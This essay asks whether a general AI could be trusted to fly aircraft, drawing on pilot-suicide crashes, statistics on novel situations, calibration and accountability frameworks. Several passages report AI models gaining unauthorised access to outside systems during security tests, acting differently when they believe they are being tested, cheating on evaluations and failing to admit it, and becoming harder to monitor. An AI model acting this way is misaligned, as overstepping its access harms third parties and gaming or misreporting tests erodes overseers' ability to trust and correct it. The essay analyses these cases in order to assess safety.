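This case shows that general intelligence is not enough to earn trust. The co-pilot had general intelligence and had passed the tests, but nobody should have trusted him with the aircraft that day. His intelligence also made him more dangerous, because he knew to wait until he was alone in the cockpit and how to keep everyone else out.

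Redundancy calculations are also unreliable when a failure can be deliberate. The 1% rule assumes that a pilot's collapse is random and no more likely when the other pilot is out of the room. The formula for a monitored component, f × (m + b), makes a similar assumption about the monitor. But a person who intends harm can wait until the safeguard is absent, and then m is close to 1 whatever its average value.

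The equipment worked as designed. The autopilot flew to the selected altitude, and the cockpit door, reinforced after the hijackings of September 2001, kept people out. The investigator quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Germanwings crash* said that no locking system can protect against threats from both sides of the door. Many airlines and regulators responded to the crash by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. An automatic pull-up like the F-16's might have prevented this descent, but only if the pilot couldn't switch it off, and pilots have good reasons to want that option.

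Sixteen months earlier, a pilot had deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard, but millions of flights end safely for every such case. These crashes show that a sufficiently general agent can use its skills against the people who depend on it, a hazard that Garmin Autoland and an automatic landing system do not add. They do not show that an AGI would have hostile aims.

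### What general AI agents did in 2026

Recent evidence about AI agents points to a different problem from the co-pilot's. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it called biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

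The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. In a later reconstruction, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The trend is encouraging, but a 30% rate would disqualify a model from any safety-critical role. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

These were exercises in attacking computers, and the models ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The biased reasoning is still relevant to flying because human crews make a similar mistake, which accident investigators call plan continuation bias. Crews continue towards the planned destination as the weather gets worse and explain away each new sign of trouble. An AGI could have the whole range of human abilities and still have this weakness.

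Meanwhile, oversight is getting harder. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. One difficulty is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

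AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argued in May that as AI systems take on longer and more independent work, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust them. A more capable agent may make fewer dangerous errors, which lowers f, but its monitor may miss a larger share of them, which raises m. The product of f and m could rise or fall, so greater capability alone doesn't establish that the agent and its monitor together are safer.

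### Why a wider range of behaviour needs more evidence

Anthropic had never tested its models with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, and says that other gaps probably remain. This is a general problem for any system with a wide range of uses, and an old result in statistics gives an idea of its size. Suppose testers run n representative trials and sort them into kinds of situation. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next trial being of a kind not yet seen is roughly:

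N₁ ÷ n

Here N₁ is the number of kinds of situation that have come up exactly once. If two kinds have come up only once in 10,000 trials of an automatic landing system, the chance that the next trial brings a new kind is about one in 5,000. An artificial captain would also have to handle sick passengers, diversions and damaged equipment. If 500 kinds had come up only once in its 10,000 trials, the chance would be about one in 20.

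The main reason for wanting an AGI is that it could handle new situations. Suppose the artificial captain handles 99% of them. It would still fail in one trial in 2,000 from novelty alone, while the landing system would fail from novelty in only one in 5,000 even if it could handle no new situations at all. The comparison is partly unfair because the landing system has an easier job and somebody else has to do the rest. But it shows why engineers prefer to make the job smaller. They can test the landing system on most of the situations it will meet. For the artificial captain, they would need evidence that it almost always generalises correctly, and nobody knows how to measure that to one part in a million.

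General systems are also harder to evaluate if their behaviour depends on whether they believe they are being tested. Given the same inputs, an autopilot performs the same calculation in a simulator as in the air. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations. Jacovi and colleagues require an evaluation that a system can pass only if it is capable of keeping its contract. A system that acts differently when it believes it is being tested could pass without being capable of keeping its contract.

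Pilots also behave better when an examiner is watching. Airlines deal with this by analysing recordings of routine flights, and they could do the same with an AGI. But they would have to let it fly first, so this would help more with supervision than with initial approval.

### Knowing when to ask for help

A general system could also have a safety advantage. A network trained to find runway corners may return four positions even when the camera is pointing at a car park. A more general system might recognise the car park, explain the problem and prompt a person for instructions. Jacovi and colleagues show how valuable explanations could be, using the example of a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals which kinds of case the model gets right, people can rely on it for those.

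Some evidence suggests that general models can do this. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents eventually realised that the systems it had entered were real and stopped immediately. But when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Another model was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised its actions.

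In the fourth incident, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A system that recognises its limits needs a way to stop and someone to hand over to. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than people could answer them. An aircraft would also need a safe way to keep flying while it waited, which is a job for conventional engineering.

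Models' accounts of their own behaviour are not yet dependable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five tried to cheat, by breaking a stated rule or going outside the task. When AISI asked them about it, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to training. AISI cautions that its detector may have missed some attempts. Five models are a small sample, but the tests showed no sign that greater capability alone makes models more honest.

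Asking for help at the right moment also requires good calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. Even good calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers to check. On one of Rabanser and colleagues' two benchmarks, recent models had not improved at identifying which of their answers needed checking.

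In its assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the history of the task. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could interpret the evidence but did so less well in the middle of the job, which may help explain why confidence goes wrong. This suggests having a fresh copy review important decisions without seeing the reasoning behind them, much as airlines train first officers to challenge a captain who is fixed on a plan. Such a review would not catch mistakes that every copy makes.

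### Who grants the authority, and who answers for harm

Even a machine with excellent judgement would need permission to act on it. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), an essay by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, describes a hypothetical air taxi over a crowded city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The software may be able to choose a new route, but Yi argues that this ability doesn't give it the right to do so. Yi proposes five conditions for granting that right, and the table applies them to the air taxi.

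| Condition | Question about the air taxi |
|---|---|
| Authority | May the software change the route without asking anyone? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that it chooses well in such weather? |
| Auditability | Can investigators reconstruct the options it had and why it chose one? |
| Adaptability | Is the permission still valid after a software update, or when weather data stop arriving? |
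| Answerability | Who has to explain the decision and correct what went wrong? |

These are proposals, not international rules. None of the five requires general intelligence, and a narrow route planner could meet them all. Yi proposes that regulators and operators sort decisions into those software may make alone, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that people review afterwards. Garmin Autoland already fits the last group. It landed the King Air near Denver without waiting for approval, and the FAA investigated later.

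Under current international rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. Developers of remotely supervised aircraft keep this arrangement by making someone on the ground the pilot in command. Yi warns that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to affect the outcome. A remote pilot supervising one aircraft over a good link may have all three, but one supervising twenty aircraft during a storm probably would not. Blaming that pilot after a crash would do little to prevent another.

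Compensating victims is the easier part of accountability. For international flights, the Montreal Convention requires airlines to pay proven damages for a passenger's death, up to a fixed limit, without proof that the airline was at fault. Airlines would still have that duty if software replaced the pilot.

Assigning blame is harder, even when the software is simple. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's evaluators. The only person charged, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022. Regulators had more success at preventing another crash, because they grounded every 737 MAX until Boeing changed it. They could ground every copy of an AGI in the same way, although an airline that depended on one model for all its flights would have to stop flying.

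The public seems to care about these questions. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an earlier EASA survey in which 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI in aviation, with accountability among their concerns. General intelligence could make that concern harder to address. If a fixed rule causes a crash, investigators can find out who wrote and approved it, but the maker of an AGI could argue that the system made its own decision in a situation no one had foreseen. Regulators can prevent that defence by holding the manufacturer and the operator responsible for every decision within the authority they asked for, whether or not they predicted it. Companies would then have a reason to ask for no more authority than their evidence supports.
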